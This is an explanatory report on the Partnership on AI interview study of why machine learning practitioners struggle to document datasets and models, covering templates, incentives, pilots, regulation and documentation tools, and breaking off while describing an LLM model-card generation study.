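# Why practitioners struggle to document machine learning systems: the Partnership on AI interview study

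## Machine learning documentation and how the study was done

Machine learning (ML) documentation is the written record of how a team built a dataset, a model or a whole system, what it is for, how well it works and where it fails. A machine learning model learns its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so an outsider can infer little from its code about how it will treat a particular case. Documentation helps customers, auditors, regulators and later team members judge whether a system suits a given use. Researchers have published several standard formats for documentation since 2018, but many teams still keep patchy records or none at all.

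To find out why practitioners struggle to document machine learning (ML) systems, Chang and Custis interviewed 24 people in industry whose work included developing or introducing ML documentation for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (2022). Chang and Custis both worked at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners come from industry, academia, civil society and the media. They presented the paper in October 2022 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. They sorted the difficulties interviewees described under three questions: why document, how to do it, and what to write.

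### What the templates record

A template is a published set of documentation questions that a team can use or adapt. Three templates come up often in this field, and they differ mainly in what they describe.

A model card describes one trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted results broken down by group, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. They compared this to car safety, where crash tests began to include dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely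 than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts.

A datasheet describes a dataset. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues grouped the questions a datasheet should answer by the stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labeling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, and they advise teams to read all of them before collecting any data.

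IBM's FactSheet covers a finished AI service. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) point out that a speech-to-speech translation service may combine separate models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis, and that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe. They modeled the format on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a supplier states that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests.

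All three formats predate today's general-purpose models. According to *EvalCards* (2025), the original model card guidance focuses on traditional evaluation and has no dedicated structure for safety tests, while datasheets don't bring together a model's results from different evaluations. The interview study is from the same period and appeared shortly before ChatGPT.

In a hypothetical example, a data scientist at a bank has to fill in four fields of a model card template for a model that approves or refuses loans.

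| Field | Entry | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative results | Among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 6% of those over 30 and 11% of those under 30 | Code: a script run on the test data |
| Training data | Applications from 2016 to 2020, with branch applications missing before 2018 | A colleague on the data team |
| Decision threshold | Approve if the predicted chance of repayment is above 85% | Memory of a meeting eight months ago |
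| Out-of-scope uses | Not for screening tenants | Judgment about how others might misuse the score |

The data scientist can rerun the script at any time. The colleague may change jobs, and the reasons for choosing 85% may already be partly forgotten. No file contains the answer about tenants, because someone has to imagine the misuse first. Software could fill in the results field and perhaps some of the training data field, but it would help much less with the rest. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets at all. They say that automating the work would defeat their aim of making dataset creators reflect on what they are doing.

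### How ABOUT ML began

The interview study came from a project that began because documentation formats were multiplying. According to the *ABOUT ML Origin Story* by Partnership on AI (PAI), Hanna Wallach, Margaret Mitchell, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Timnit Gebru, whose research included datasheets and model cards, held a series of meetings around 2018 and 2019. Wallach and Mitchell then suggested that PAI take on the work. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM also approached PAI about documentation (Varshney is a co-author of the FactSheets paper), and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped argue for uniting the templates in one program. Partnership on AI (2019) announced the program, "Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles" (ABOUT ML), on April 25, 2019.

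Transparency had wide support at the time, but there was little agreement on what it required. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, cite a collection of 50 statements of AI principles, 47 of which mention transparency. The available documentation templates ranged from one page to more than ten, and each team had to work out for itself which questions mattered. ABOUT ML was meant to condense these templates into shared guidelines that teams could adapt. Following a procedure borrowed from internet standards bodies, PAI published drafts, took public comments, and had a 30-person steering committee approve releases by "rough consensus". It also planned panels of people who are affected by a technology but rarely consulted by its makers.

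Raji and Yang treat documentation as both an artifact and a process. The artifact is the finished document, which they compare to the nutrition label on food, and the process is the series of steps people follow to produce it. The distinction matters because the timing of a question changes what a team can do with the answer. Partnership on AI's *Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML* gives the example of whether users have consented to be in a dataset. A team that considers this before collecting data can make sure it gets their consent, but one that considers it only after training and testing the system has to look for some other remedy. In its *Literature Review*, a section of the project's reference document, Partnership on AI accepts that teams can document older systems in retrospect but cautions that some facts may be permanently lost by then.

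PAI had a list of likely obstacles well before the interview study. The first draft of its guidance, from July 2019, included a chapter, Partnership on AI's *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation*, with six of them:

- finding or building test data that represent the people a system will serve
- choosing among many measures of performance and fairness
- protecting privacy, since checking results by group requires demographic data that can identify people
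- getting teams inside and outside the organization to cooperate and pay for the work
- fear of giving away trade secrets
- fear of showing attackers where a system is weak

Partnership on AI's later *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation* added two more obstacles. Documentation takes time, and some developers adjust a model until the result "looks right", which leaves no formal decision to write down.

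Most of the original six items concern measurement or disclosure, and only the one on cooperation is about how organizations work. Raji and Yang had already called for a deeper study of institutional structures. Partnership on AI's advertisement *PAI Program Initiative Research Fellow* lists planning research into the challenges of implementing documentation as one of the duties, and Chang did the interview research as a PAI research fellow. The 2019 chapter's stated goal was to help practitioners "foresee challenges in their own settings" and offer them solutions. Chang and Custis describe their paper's purpose in almost the same words, so it is reasonable to read the interviews as an attempt to supply the evidence the chapter lacked.

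### The interviews

Chang and Custis asked what organizational challenges teams developing AI products face in implementing documentation, and how organizations currently address those challenges. They saw two gaps in earlier research. Most of it took place at large multinational technology companies, often around a tool designed for one company, and it covered problems more than solutions.

The researchers began with group interviews at six organizations in PAI's network to get a broad sense of the difficulties. They then held 60-minute individual interviews over Zoom. These were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer worked from a guide but could depart from it. The guide covered how participants documented their work, what had motivated them to start, what stood in the way and what they had tried. Each participant received US$75 and, within a couple of days, a transcript they could remove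 anything from.

The researchers recruited participants through convenience sampling, which means choosing suitable people who are easy to reach instead of drawing them at random. They contacted documentation experts and posted on social media, and volunteers filled in a questionnaire. To qualify, a person had to work in the AI industry and be developing or implementing documentation of data, models or systems at the time.

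Of the 24 participants, 12 worked at AI platform companies, 8 at Big Tech corporations and 4 at consulting firms. Fourteen were data scientists or ML engineers. The others were four executives, three product managers, two people in ethics or policy roles and one technical writer. Fourteen participants lived in the United States and the other ten in ten different countries, among them Ireland, Japan, India and Egypt. (Chang and Custis also mention 24 interviews, one of them with two people, which would make 25 participants. Their other totals all come to 24.)

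The study used thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads the transcripts, labels passages by topic and groups the labels into larger themes. The main researcher extracted 419 quotes, about 17 per participant, on current practice, challenges and solutions. This researcher then labeled the quotes, grouped them into three themes and revised the themes after feedback from nine colleagues.

The paper groups the barriers under why, how and what, but Chang grouped them differently at a November 2021 event, Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML, The Value of ML Documentation Webinar* (2021), as organizational culture, technical barriers and practitioner challenges. The difficulty of predicting what harm a system might later do was a practitioner challenge in the webinar, while the paper places it under the question of what to write. Chang and Custis say they organized the final themes so that practitioners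 could use them, so the three questions are best read as a convenient arrangement of the obstacles.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

Long interviews suit this question because an engineer with an hour to talk can explain which piece of information was missing and who had it. A survey with a fixed list of obstacles would have missed any that weren't on the list. The study also included companies outside Big Tech, which most earlier work had not.

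The study's largest weakness is its choice of participants. Only people who already worked on documentation could take part, so the sample excludes people who avoid it and companies that never started. Their reasons would matter most in explaining why documentation does not happen, but the study's information about them comes mainly from colleagues who were trying to persuade them. Participants had also invested effort in documentation and volunteered to talk to an organization that promotes it, so they may have had a higher opinion of it than most of their profession does.

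Chang and Custis give few counts. They report that nine of the 24 participants used publicly available templates, but for most findings they write "some", "many" or "a few". Readers can learn that an obstacle exists and how practitioners experience it, but not whether it is more common than another. Chang and Custis also report no measure of agreement between coders. The nine colleagues' comments on the themes are useful, but they don't replace having a second person code the same transcripts independently. Not every approach to thematic analysis requires this, but it would have helped here because one person did most of the coding.

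The remedies need the most caution because they are what interviewees said had worked for them. Nobody compared a team's documentation before and after it adopted a remedy, and Chang and Custis leave testing their recommendations to future work.

The presentation also has some slips. Several quotes are labeled C7 or P15, where C stands for a consulting firm and P for an AI platform company, but neither label appears in the table of participants. The table does list P7 and C15, and its numbers run from 1 to 24 without a gap, so the quotes probably come from those two participants and have the wrong letters. The table also has no category for startups, although the paper includes separate conclusions about them. One startup's chief technology officer is listed among the platform companies. It is unclear how many other participants worked at startups, so the conclusions about startups could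 rest on very few people.

The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to all practitioners or organizations, because the data are qualitative and only a few participants came from each type of organization. Those participants were also spread over many roles, company sizes, fields and countries.

### The design of the pilots

PAI also tested its advice in three collaborations, the ABOUT ML pilots. The first was with Biologit, an Irish startup whose product collects drug safety information from medical journals. The second was with the UN's humanitarian office (UN OCHA), and the third was with Intuit, a large financial software company. According to Tanjaya (2024), in *Documentation for Better Transparency*, the pilots were meant to test and improve the usability of ABOUT ML's recommendations in real organizations.

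The three pilots had much the same design. In each, PAI staff led a small team through online workshops, where members reviewed their existing documents and mapped out who would read them and what those readers needed. Participants in the Biologit pilot, described in Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice*, also kept a weekly online diary and answered a survey at three points. In the surveys, they picked the challenges they faced from a list of nine and rated the time, effort, money and staff that documentation required on a scale from 1 to 5.

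The pilots were very small. Tanjaya's *ABOUT ML in Practice* lists five workshops in 2023 with four Intuit employees, only one of whom wrote any journal entries. At UN OCHA, three people answered the survey before the pilot and four answered it midway. None of the pilots had a comparison group, so a change in a team's view of documentation could have come from the workshops, a product launch, or different people answering the survey. The surveys also recorded only what participants thought of their documentation, not whether it improved.

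Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) also describes its partner in the UN OCHA pilot inconsistently. The partner's profile describes a mature organization founded in 1991 with more than 1,000 staff. A few pages later, under "Our Approach", the partner has six team members and is "a startup preparing a product launch". Much of that passage matches PAI's account of the Biologit pilot nearly word for word, so someone apparently copied it from there. Other parts of the summary confirm that UN OCHA's team took part in four workshops and answered repeated surveys. Only the startup passage mentions the weekly diary, so UN OCHA's staff may never have kept one.

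## Why documentation gets low priority

Documentation takes time to write, and its benefits mostly come later, often to someone other than the writer. One of the difficulties interviewees raised most often with Chang and Custis was seeing the value of this work to their organization or themselves. Practitioners also generally did not see how a model card's questions about harm applied to them.

### Organizations see little return

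An interviewee at a consulting firm said that people can't find a reason to pay for something when they see no direct value in it. Documentation takes up working hours immediately, while many of its benefits come from avoiding problems, such as repeating a mistake. Organizations in the study tended to put other work first when no regulation or business requirement forced them to document.

Companies were also hesitant to be transparent because they guard the details of how their models work. This explains missing public documents better than missing internal ones, since a company can keep a detailed record for its own staff and publish a shorter version.

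The pressure is stronger at startups. One founder called documentation a "luxury" compared with building the product, and another interviewee said their products weren't mature enough for thorough documentation. A startup's chief technology officer could not justify hiring a risk manager because the board would prefer another data scientist or more features. Chang and Custis attribute this to a lack of resources, but the officer's board would have paid for a different hire. A small company may have more to lose from poor records, because it can lose most of what it knows about a model when one person leaves.

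At consulting firms and AI platform companies, the priority of documentation depends largely on the client. Some clients asked for thorough documentation, while others explicitly told practitioners not to prioritize it. Clients' problems and requirements vary so much that these firms find it hard to settle on a standard format. Some consultants also felt unsure about telling a client what counts as "ethical". Clients may not read the documentation either. One interviewee thought most people would rather call tech support, which would leave the firm answering their questions even after paying for the documentation.

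### The writer bears the cost

The people who write documentation may not benefit from it, even when their company would. An interviewee who led documentation work at a large company said practitioners get very little out of model cards and wonder why they should write down what they already know. Some engineers and developers saw documentation as non-technical work that did not affect their performance reviews or promotions, and preferred to spend the time on technical projects.

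Several of these descriptions come from managers and advocates talking about other people. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company. They chose people who worked with datasets, whether or not they were interested in documentation. Between two interviews, they asked each participant to complete a 51-question datasheet for a dataset they had recently used.

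One data scientist said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Participants generally wanted to record only what they needed to tell whether they had permission to use a dataset. They judged their existing notes by whether they could follow them themselves, and seldom considered what an outsider would need. After the exercise, most of them thought documentation was useful in general, but they doubted that it would be worth their own effort.

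Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reached similar conclusions after reviewing 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies (eight publications count as both). They found that organizations rarely prioritize documentation unless regulations require it or clients ask for it, and that practitioners consider it less relevant to promotion than development work. However, they support the claim about promotion with only two studies, by Chang and Custis and by Heger and colleagues, and the claim about organizations with those two and a study on computer vision datasets. The review therefore adds little independent confirmation of the earlier findings on incentives.

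According to other studies the paper cites, practitioners short of time copy text from documents about other systems, leave questions blank, or record only what they find useful themselves. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the resulting documents can misinform the people who rely on them. A company that demands documents without allowing time for them may get a full set of forms with wrong answers.

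### Six benefits, and who receives them

The interviewees' first remedy was to explain the value of documentation to colleagues, and they reported six benefits from their own work. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to sort these benefits by who receives them, which Chang and Custis do not do.

| Reported benefit | How it works | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Projects grow more easily | New colleagues and other groups can learn about a project from its records | Newcomers and other teams |
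| Teams are more coherent | Colleagues can see what others are doing and help when they get stuck | The whole team, including the writer |
| The organization remembers what it learned | Records of past projects guide new decisions and help prevent repeated mistakes | Whoever runs the next project |
| Errors are easier to trace | A record of how a team built a system makes it easier to untangle years later | Whoever maintains the system |
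| Models are more robust | Rigorous testing before launch reveals gaps and possible biases | Users and the company |
| Users trust the system more | Customers who know how a model works can use it more efficiently | Customers and the company |

Most of these gains go to someone other than the writer. Suppose the data scientist in the earlier loan example spends two days on a model card, and the card later saves three colleagues two days each. The bank saves four days overall, but the data scientist loses two days of work that counts toward promotion. Telling the data scientist about the bank's gain does not change that. To change it, the bank would have to give credit for the card, set aside time for it, or require it before the project counts as finished.

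People who write documentation do sometimes benefit from it themselves. One engineer told Chang and Custis that looking back at earlier work saved the team a lot of time, and in a stable team the person who wrote the documentation may well be the one who later needs it. In the study by Heger and colleagues, one team had built a model on a dataset with no record of the data's origin. A member described the data as "useless just because there was no documentation on it." After that experience, the team needed no persuading to create its own short datasheet, which it kept as a text file alongside its code.

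Another participant in that study wanted documentation to "keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted." An engineer who answers the same question every week has a selfish reason to write the answer down. But the written answer only prevents interruptions if colleagues read it, and the same participant complained that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting anyway.

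Showing colleagues a working example may also help. A product manager in Chang and Custis's study presented the team's use of model cards at a company-wide meeting, and other teams asked to learn more. Their interest doesn't mean they went on to produce model cards, and Chang and Custis acknowledge that the company leaders' existing support for work on transparency and ethics may have contributed to it.

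Chang and Custis did not measure any of the six benefits. Winecoff and Bogen found little empirical evidence directly linking documentation to better governance of AI systems. They discuss a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd in which engineers and data scientists who had a datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Many of those without one recognized similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to plan how to act on them. The experiment tested people who read a datasheet, so it does not show that writing one has the same effect.

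### Why ask about harm?

A policy manager who was introducing documentation across a large company told Chang and Custis that teams found it very hard to see why a model card's questions were relevant to their work. The manager described a "very large disconnect" between people who build AI every day and the harms it might cause. Another interviewee said that responsible AI takes more than using a certain software library. Developers also have to think about where a model will operate and how harm could arise there, which few of them have learned to do.

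The interviewees' second remedy was therefore training. One company held talks for its data scientists on topics such as bias, and another gave all employees an online course on what AI ethics is, why it matters and what incidents have happened. A few interviewees also wanted material for product managers and senior leaders. They stressed that leaders had to push for change, and one suggested teaching ethics as part of machine learning education.

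The 2020 interviews give some reason for caution about training. Although datasheets include questions on consent, privacy and unfair treatment, Heger and colleagues had to prompt participants, some more than once, before they connected the questions with responsible AI. Even a participant who had trained to become their team's contact for responsible AI mentioned it as a benefit of documentation only after listing other benefits and being prompted. This is a single case, and someone can understand harms well and still think of saved time first. But it suggests that training may not be enough to make people think about harm while they fill in a form.

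Some participants objected to questions they understood. One datasheet question is whether anyone has analyzed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it. A data scientist replied that documentation should list approved uses, since people could abuse any data to cause harm. Training might change this person's mind about whose job it is to consider misuse, but it would not give them more time to do so or make their manager value the answer.

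### Review by volunteers at the UN

PAI's pilot with UN OCHA gave outside teams a possible incentive to document their models. UN OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data runs a peer review process for models intended to predict humanitarian crises. A team from another organization volunteers a model, finished or still exploratory, and fills in a model card and other documents. Volunteer experts then review the model's technical and ethical aspects, while Centre staff coordinate the process. Participating teams can improve their models and gain something like an endorsement.

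In the workshops, PAI and the UN OCHA team mapped what the people in this process might feel and what might motivate them or hold them back. Most of the results are the participants' guesses about others, since the submitting teams did not give their own views.

According to Partnership on AI, the workshops identified these likely worries among submitting teams:

- reviewers might call the model "unethical", or the review might bring bad publicity
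- the plan for using the model might expose weaknesses elsewhere in the organization
- the model card would take a long time, especially if one organization built the model and another was putting it to use
- publishing the review would carry a high risk for little apparent reward

Teams that come to the review because they want approval also have a reason to make themselves look good. The workshops raised the possibility that teams would describe an idealized process to avoid criticism and attract funding. The coordinators worried that teams would leave unflattering information off the model card, and saw it as part of their job to "pry if needed". Rewarding teams for submitting documents therefore does not necessarily encourage honesty. The interviews covered this problem less because they dealt mainly with how to get people to document in the first place.

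Reviewers also had an incentive problem. They worked unpaid in their spare time and were not always sure how much to do, such as whether to run the model's code. They relied on the submitting team's own description, which was not neutral. They often did not learn whether anyone had acted on their advice, which reviewers had complained about in surveys.

To attract more participants, the UN OCHA team considered replacing the long introductory document with a single page about the benefits, making the review lighter, and starting it earlier, while teams were still developing their models. It also considered promoting the process through a public archive of past reviews and recommendations from previous participants. A tougher proposal was to treat the use of unreviewed models as irresponsible, much as academics distrust unreviewed results. PAI reported no tests of these ideas. In the final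 survey, one participant said the team still had to implement what it had learned, and there was a request for more concrete action.

A public archive could work against the other ideas. It would make the reviewers' work more visible and reward teams with good results, but it would also increase the fear of bad publicity. The Centre could reduce that fear by giving teams an early private review and letting them decide later whether to publish it, although the archive would then contain mostly favorable reviews.

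### Has the law forced companies to document?

Chang and Custis found in 2022 that no regulation forced organizations to document their machine learning systems. The European Union's AI Act has since introduced documentation requirements, but as of December 2026 they apply mainly to companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

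| Rules | Who must follow them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Companies that provide these models | In force since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed until December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Mainly providers of AI for products such as surgical robots | Delayed until August 2, 2028 |

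Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and give certain technical documentation to the companies that build on their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission says most of them have signed a voluntary code of practice for doing this.

The high-risk rules, which require, among other things, technical documentation, would apply to many more of the ordinary systems that practitioners build. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans as a high-risk use, so the rules would cover a bank's loan model like the one in the earlier example. The EU postponed these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces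 New Rules*.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for how companies should comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

California has also passed a law on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. As its name suggests, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act similarly focuses on the most advanced AI.

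Early evidence from Europe suggests that a legal duty without enforcement did not change much. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes a search for the summaries that providers must publish under the EU AI Act. By January 20, 2026, more than five months after the duty began, the search had found only four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss National AI Initiative, Speakleash and Bria AI. It may have missed some, because the Act does not specify one place to publish them. It also took place more than six months before enforcement began, so it can't show how companies respond to the prospect of a penalty.

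A broader measure also shows that companies withhold a great deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, an overlap that can inflate the results.

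The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Other signs of decline don't depend on the scoring. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the training compute and energy use it had reported a year earlier. But the index measures what companies make public, and some of those with low scores may keep thorough internal records.

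Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. This fits the interviewees' experience that documentation depends on what clients ask for, though business customers may not be the only reason for the higher scores. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to earn an excellent one.

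Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information on topics such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The researchers also finished scoring before October 2025, within two months of the EU duties taking effect, so the index could capture little of the law's influence.

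## How documentation is produced and kept up to date

Even practitioners willing to write documentation often told Chang and Custis that the process was tedious and slow. Much of the tedium came from gathering the information.

### Gathering the facts

Interviewees often documented a dataset or model by running fairness and explainability tools on it. Fairness tools compare a model's results across groups of people, and explainability tools estimate which inputs drive its predictions. Many of these tools require programming skills, which is a barrier for non-technical colleagues. Interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of tools and wanted a repository of them.

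Some participants did not know which fairness metric to report. Suppose a bank tests its loan model on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger past borrowers, and 900 of the older group and 700 of the younger group repaid. A model that predicted perfectly would refuse 10% of the older group and 30% of the younger group. The groups look unequal if the bank compares overall refusal rates, but equal if it compares refusal rates among the people who repaid, which are zero in both groups. Software can calculate both metrics, but someone at the bank has to decide which one matters.

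Other tools did not fit the way people worked. One interviewee found it hard to combine a documentation tool with ordinary Python code because the tool had a separate interface. Another said that when tools don't connect well, a team has to write software to link them or do the work by hand. A data scientist got an error every time they tried to export results from a profiling tool. The data scientist suspected that better tools would come once more people understood the need for them.

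The same data scientist had to write code to answer each question about a column of data, then copy the result into the document. They also had to ask several people to learn one thing about a single feature (an input to the model). These are the most detailed complaints in this part of the study, and they all come from one participant. They illustrate well how the work becomes tedious, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

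Practitioners who worked for clients sometimes had to ask them for missing information. One said the client may not know either, in which case the information stays unknown.

Staff turnover was a major challenge, especially at larger organizations. When the person responsible for a model changed teams or left, their knowledge of it often went with them. In one case, a model changed many times within a few months and its owner then left the company, which made the documentation hard to update.

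### Documentation across a large company

Big Tech companies use so many models that they must choose which ones to document. The models differ in maturity and impact, so it would make sense to start with those that affect people most. But to rank models by impact, a company has to know what each one does and who uses it, which is information the missing documentation would include.

Older models were especially hard to document because their owners had often moved on. Companies also struggled to introduce one template for everyone because teams built their models with different software. A script that collects test results from one team's system may not work on another's. Some terms meant different things to different teams, particularly to those that built products and those that reviewed them. Two teams could fill in the same field with different kinds of information without noticing.

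Partnership on AI (PAI) studied similar problems inside one company through a pilot with Intuit, which has more than 10,000 employees. PAI reports that one of the four participants worked on responsible AI and legal matters, one developed models, and two built systems to support data scientists and engineers. They examined a model used on the ID fields of tax documents. The model's records were spread across Jira (task tracking), Slack (messaging), Google Docs and Sheets, GitHub (code storage) and Jupyter notebooks.

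The model's own team had good documentation practices, despite some limits in its tools and slow updates. The greater difficulty was between teams, which shared information through ad hoc requests. Each team leader was responsible for their own team's documentation, and common standards were unclear. Participants found older models and datasets harder to trace because teams had reached different stages of documentation.

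Intuit already had a review process that was meant to set common rules and help newer teams agree early on what to document. Participants thought all the teams involved should support this process, but the teams worked in such different ways that they found it hard to agree.

Intuit's pilot team hoped to automate much of the documentation work and collect the documents on an internal platform. Its responsible AI and legal staff wanted to see all the company's models in one place. PAI did not report whether Intuit built the platform.

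### Notes, shared documents and forcing functions

Interviewees most often mentioned ordinary collaboration tools: GitHub, Confluence (a company wiki), Google Docs and Overleaf (an online editor for technical documents). A shared document gives colleagues one place to add and look up information, but this advantage is lost when a team uses several such places. A member of the UN OCHA pilot team, quoted by Partnership on AI, described its information as "highly scattered" across Google Drive, Sharepoint, Slack and email. According to a comment from the same pilot, some information is too sensitive for widely accessible sheets, so staff keep parallel records, which takes more time.

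Many participants in the interview study found it effective to write rough notes as they worked and polish them later. One consultant saved important parameters and metrics to a file throughout a project and used the file to write the documentation at the end. Others polished their notes at the end of each stage. Taking notes during the work reduces the need to reconstruct facts from memory, and the notes remain if their writer leaves. But a list of parameters doesn't include the reasons for choosing them, and starting to take notes now doesn't help a team document a model it finished years ago.

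Chang and Custis also recommend "time allocation", but they give no example of a team that tried it. They base the recommendation on two engineers who found it hard to switch between writing code and writing prose, and on the fact that managers and clients often set aside no time for documentation. Protected time would help people who are too busy to write down what they know, but it would help much less if that knowledge has already been lost.

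The other main remedy was a forcing function, a workflow step that a team cannot complete without the documentation. Interviewees described four. The table lists them and adds a judgment of what each can and cannot fix.

| Forcing function | Obstacle it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation required for the review before launch | Teams postpone the work indefinitely | Facts forgotten before the review, and changes after launch |
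| Documentation as a project deliverable | Project plans leave no room for it | Changes after the team hands over the project |
| Documentation as a task in an agile workflow | Details are lost before anyone writes them down | Anything for which nobody creates a task |
| Meetings built around documents | Nobody reads the documents or notices gaps | Documents that no meeting discusses |

In an agile workflow, a team works in short cycles and tracks each task as a "ticket". One engineer said documentation tickets motivated him because finishing a ticket was rewarding in itself. Another team reviewed its completed tickets and moved the information into its documentation, which kept important details from being lost.

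A participant at a large company said that regular check-ins, and big meetings with people who did not normally see their work, encouraged careful writing. Documentation was already part of that company's culture, so meetings may work less well elsewhere. Their advantage over the other three forcing functions is that somebody is likely to read the document, whereas launch reviewers may check only that a card exists.

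None of the four makes a tool easier to use or recovers what a departed colleague knew. They also do little for models launched before the requirement existed, unless the company requires documentation again whenever a model changes.

### Keeping the record current

In PAI's pilots, participants often chose "maintaining and updating documentation" from the list of nine challenges. Tanjaya reports the three most common choices in each pilot and how participants rated the costs.

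| Pilot | Most common challenges | Costs rated high | Cost rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologit | Maintaining and updating; unclear audience; making technical information less technical | Time, effort | Money |
| UN OCHA | Maintaining and updating; unclear audience; making technical information less technical | Time, effort | Money |
| Intuit | Maintaining and updating; tracking down information from data or model owners; fitting in with current tools | Time | Money |

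The survey's example of a financial cost was buying new software, and it covered time and staff separately, so the low rating for money does not mean that documentation costs little. As Tanjaya points out, an organization still pays indirectly for the hours its employees spend. The ratings suggest that the pilot teams needed more working time and could mostly manage with the software they had.

Chang and Custis had not listed updating as a separate obstacle, but they mentioned it in connection with other problems, such as model owners who left and small companies that lacked the resources to maintain documents. The difference may come partly from the method, since people are more likely to report a problem when they see it on a list. The pilot teams also had existing documents to maintain, which gave them more reason to worry about updates than a team still writing its first model card. Partnership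 on AI describes Biologit's documentation as extensive even before the pilot.

At UN OCHA, the most common challenge changed during the pilot. In the first survey, making information less technical and not knowing the audience tied for first. In the second, updating documentation came first and not knowing the audience came second. PAI had used the first results to plan workshops about audiences, so participants may have made progress on that problem and turned to another. But both surveys were very small, and one more person answered the second, which alone could have changed the order.

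A member of the Biologit team said the company had not clearly defined what should "trigger the production and refresh of documentation." Staff wrote most documents when a need arose or long after a release, so they could miss some altogether and let others go out of date.

A clear trigger for updates would deal with this more directly than a launch review. If the bank in the earlier example raised its approval threshold from 85% to 88%, the refusal rates in its model card would be wrong from that day. The bank could refuse to use a new threshold until someone had rerun the tests and recorded the reason for the change. The amount of work would depend on how often the model changes, and a team that adjusts its model every week would soon want software to do part of it.

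### A notebook tool that prompts the writer

Many engineers in the interview study wanted automation. They suggested a tool that captures information throughout a model's development, or an interactive one that prompts the user with questions.

Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, was an early attempt at the first kind. It reports statistics and test results directly from code. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for model cards and found only one project that used the toolkit. They suspect that few people adopted it because it helps little with the sections someone has to write, such as those on intentions and ethical concerns.

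Their own tool, DocML, is closer to the second kind. It is an extension for JupyterLab, a program for working with notebooks that combine code, results and written notes. DocML shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what each should contain and links to good examples. It warns users about empty sections when they export the card. Users can also link a section to the code it describes, so anyone who later changes the code can find the text that may need updating.

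Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people, randomly divided into two groups of eight. Everyone received a notebook and a flawed model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card.

Three of the eight people in the DocML group added material on ethics, while nobody in the other group did. This is a small difference, and one of the three could not open DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault. The tool had a clearer effect on consistency. In the first task, six of the eight people in the DocML group kept the notebook's notes and the model card consistent, compared with two of the eight in the other group.

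DocML did not help people find existing mistakes. Each group had 24 chances to correct an error, three per person. The DocML group corrected nine and the other group ten. The experiment was too short to show whether people would keep updating their documents over months, and both groups had just been told about model cards.

### Model cards written by language models

Language models can now draft a whole model card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested this in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, using 48 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed the existing cards and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, along with a research paper if there was one. They instructed it to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain enough.

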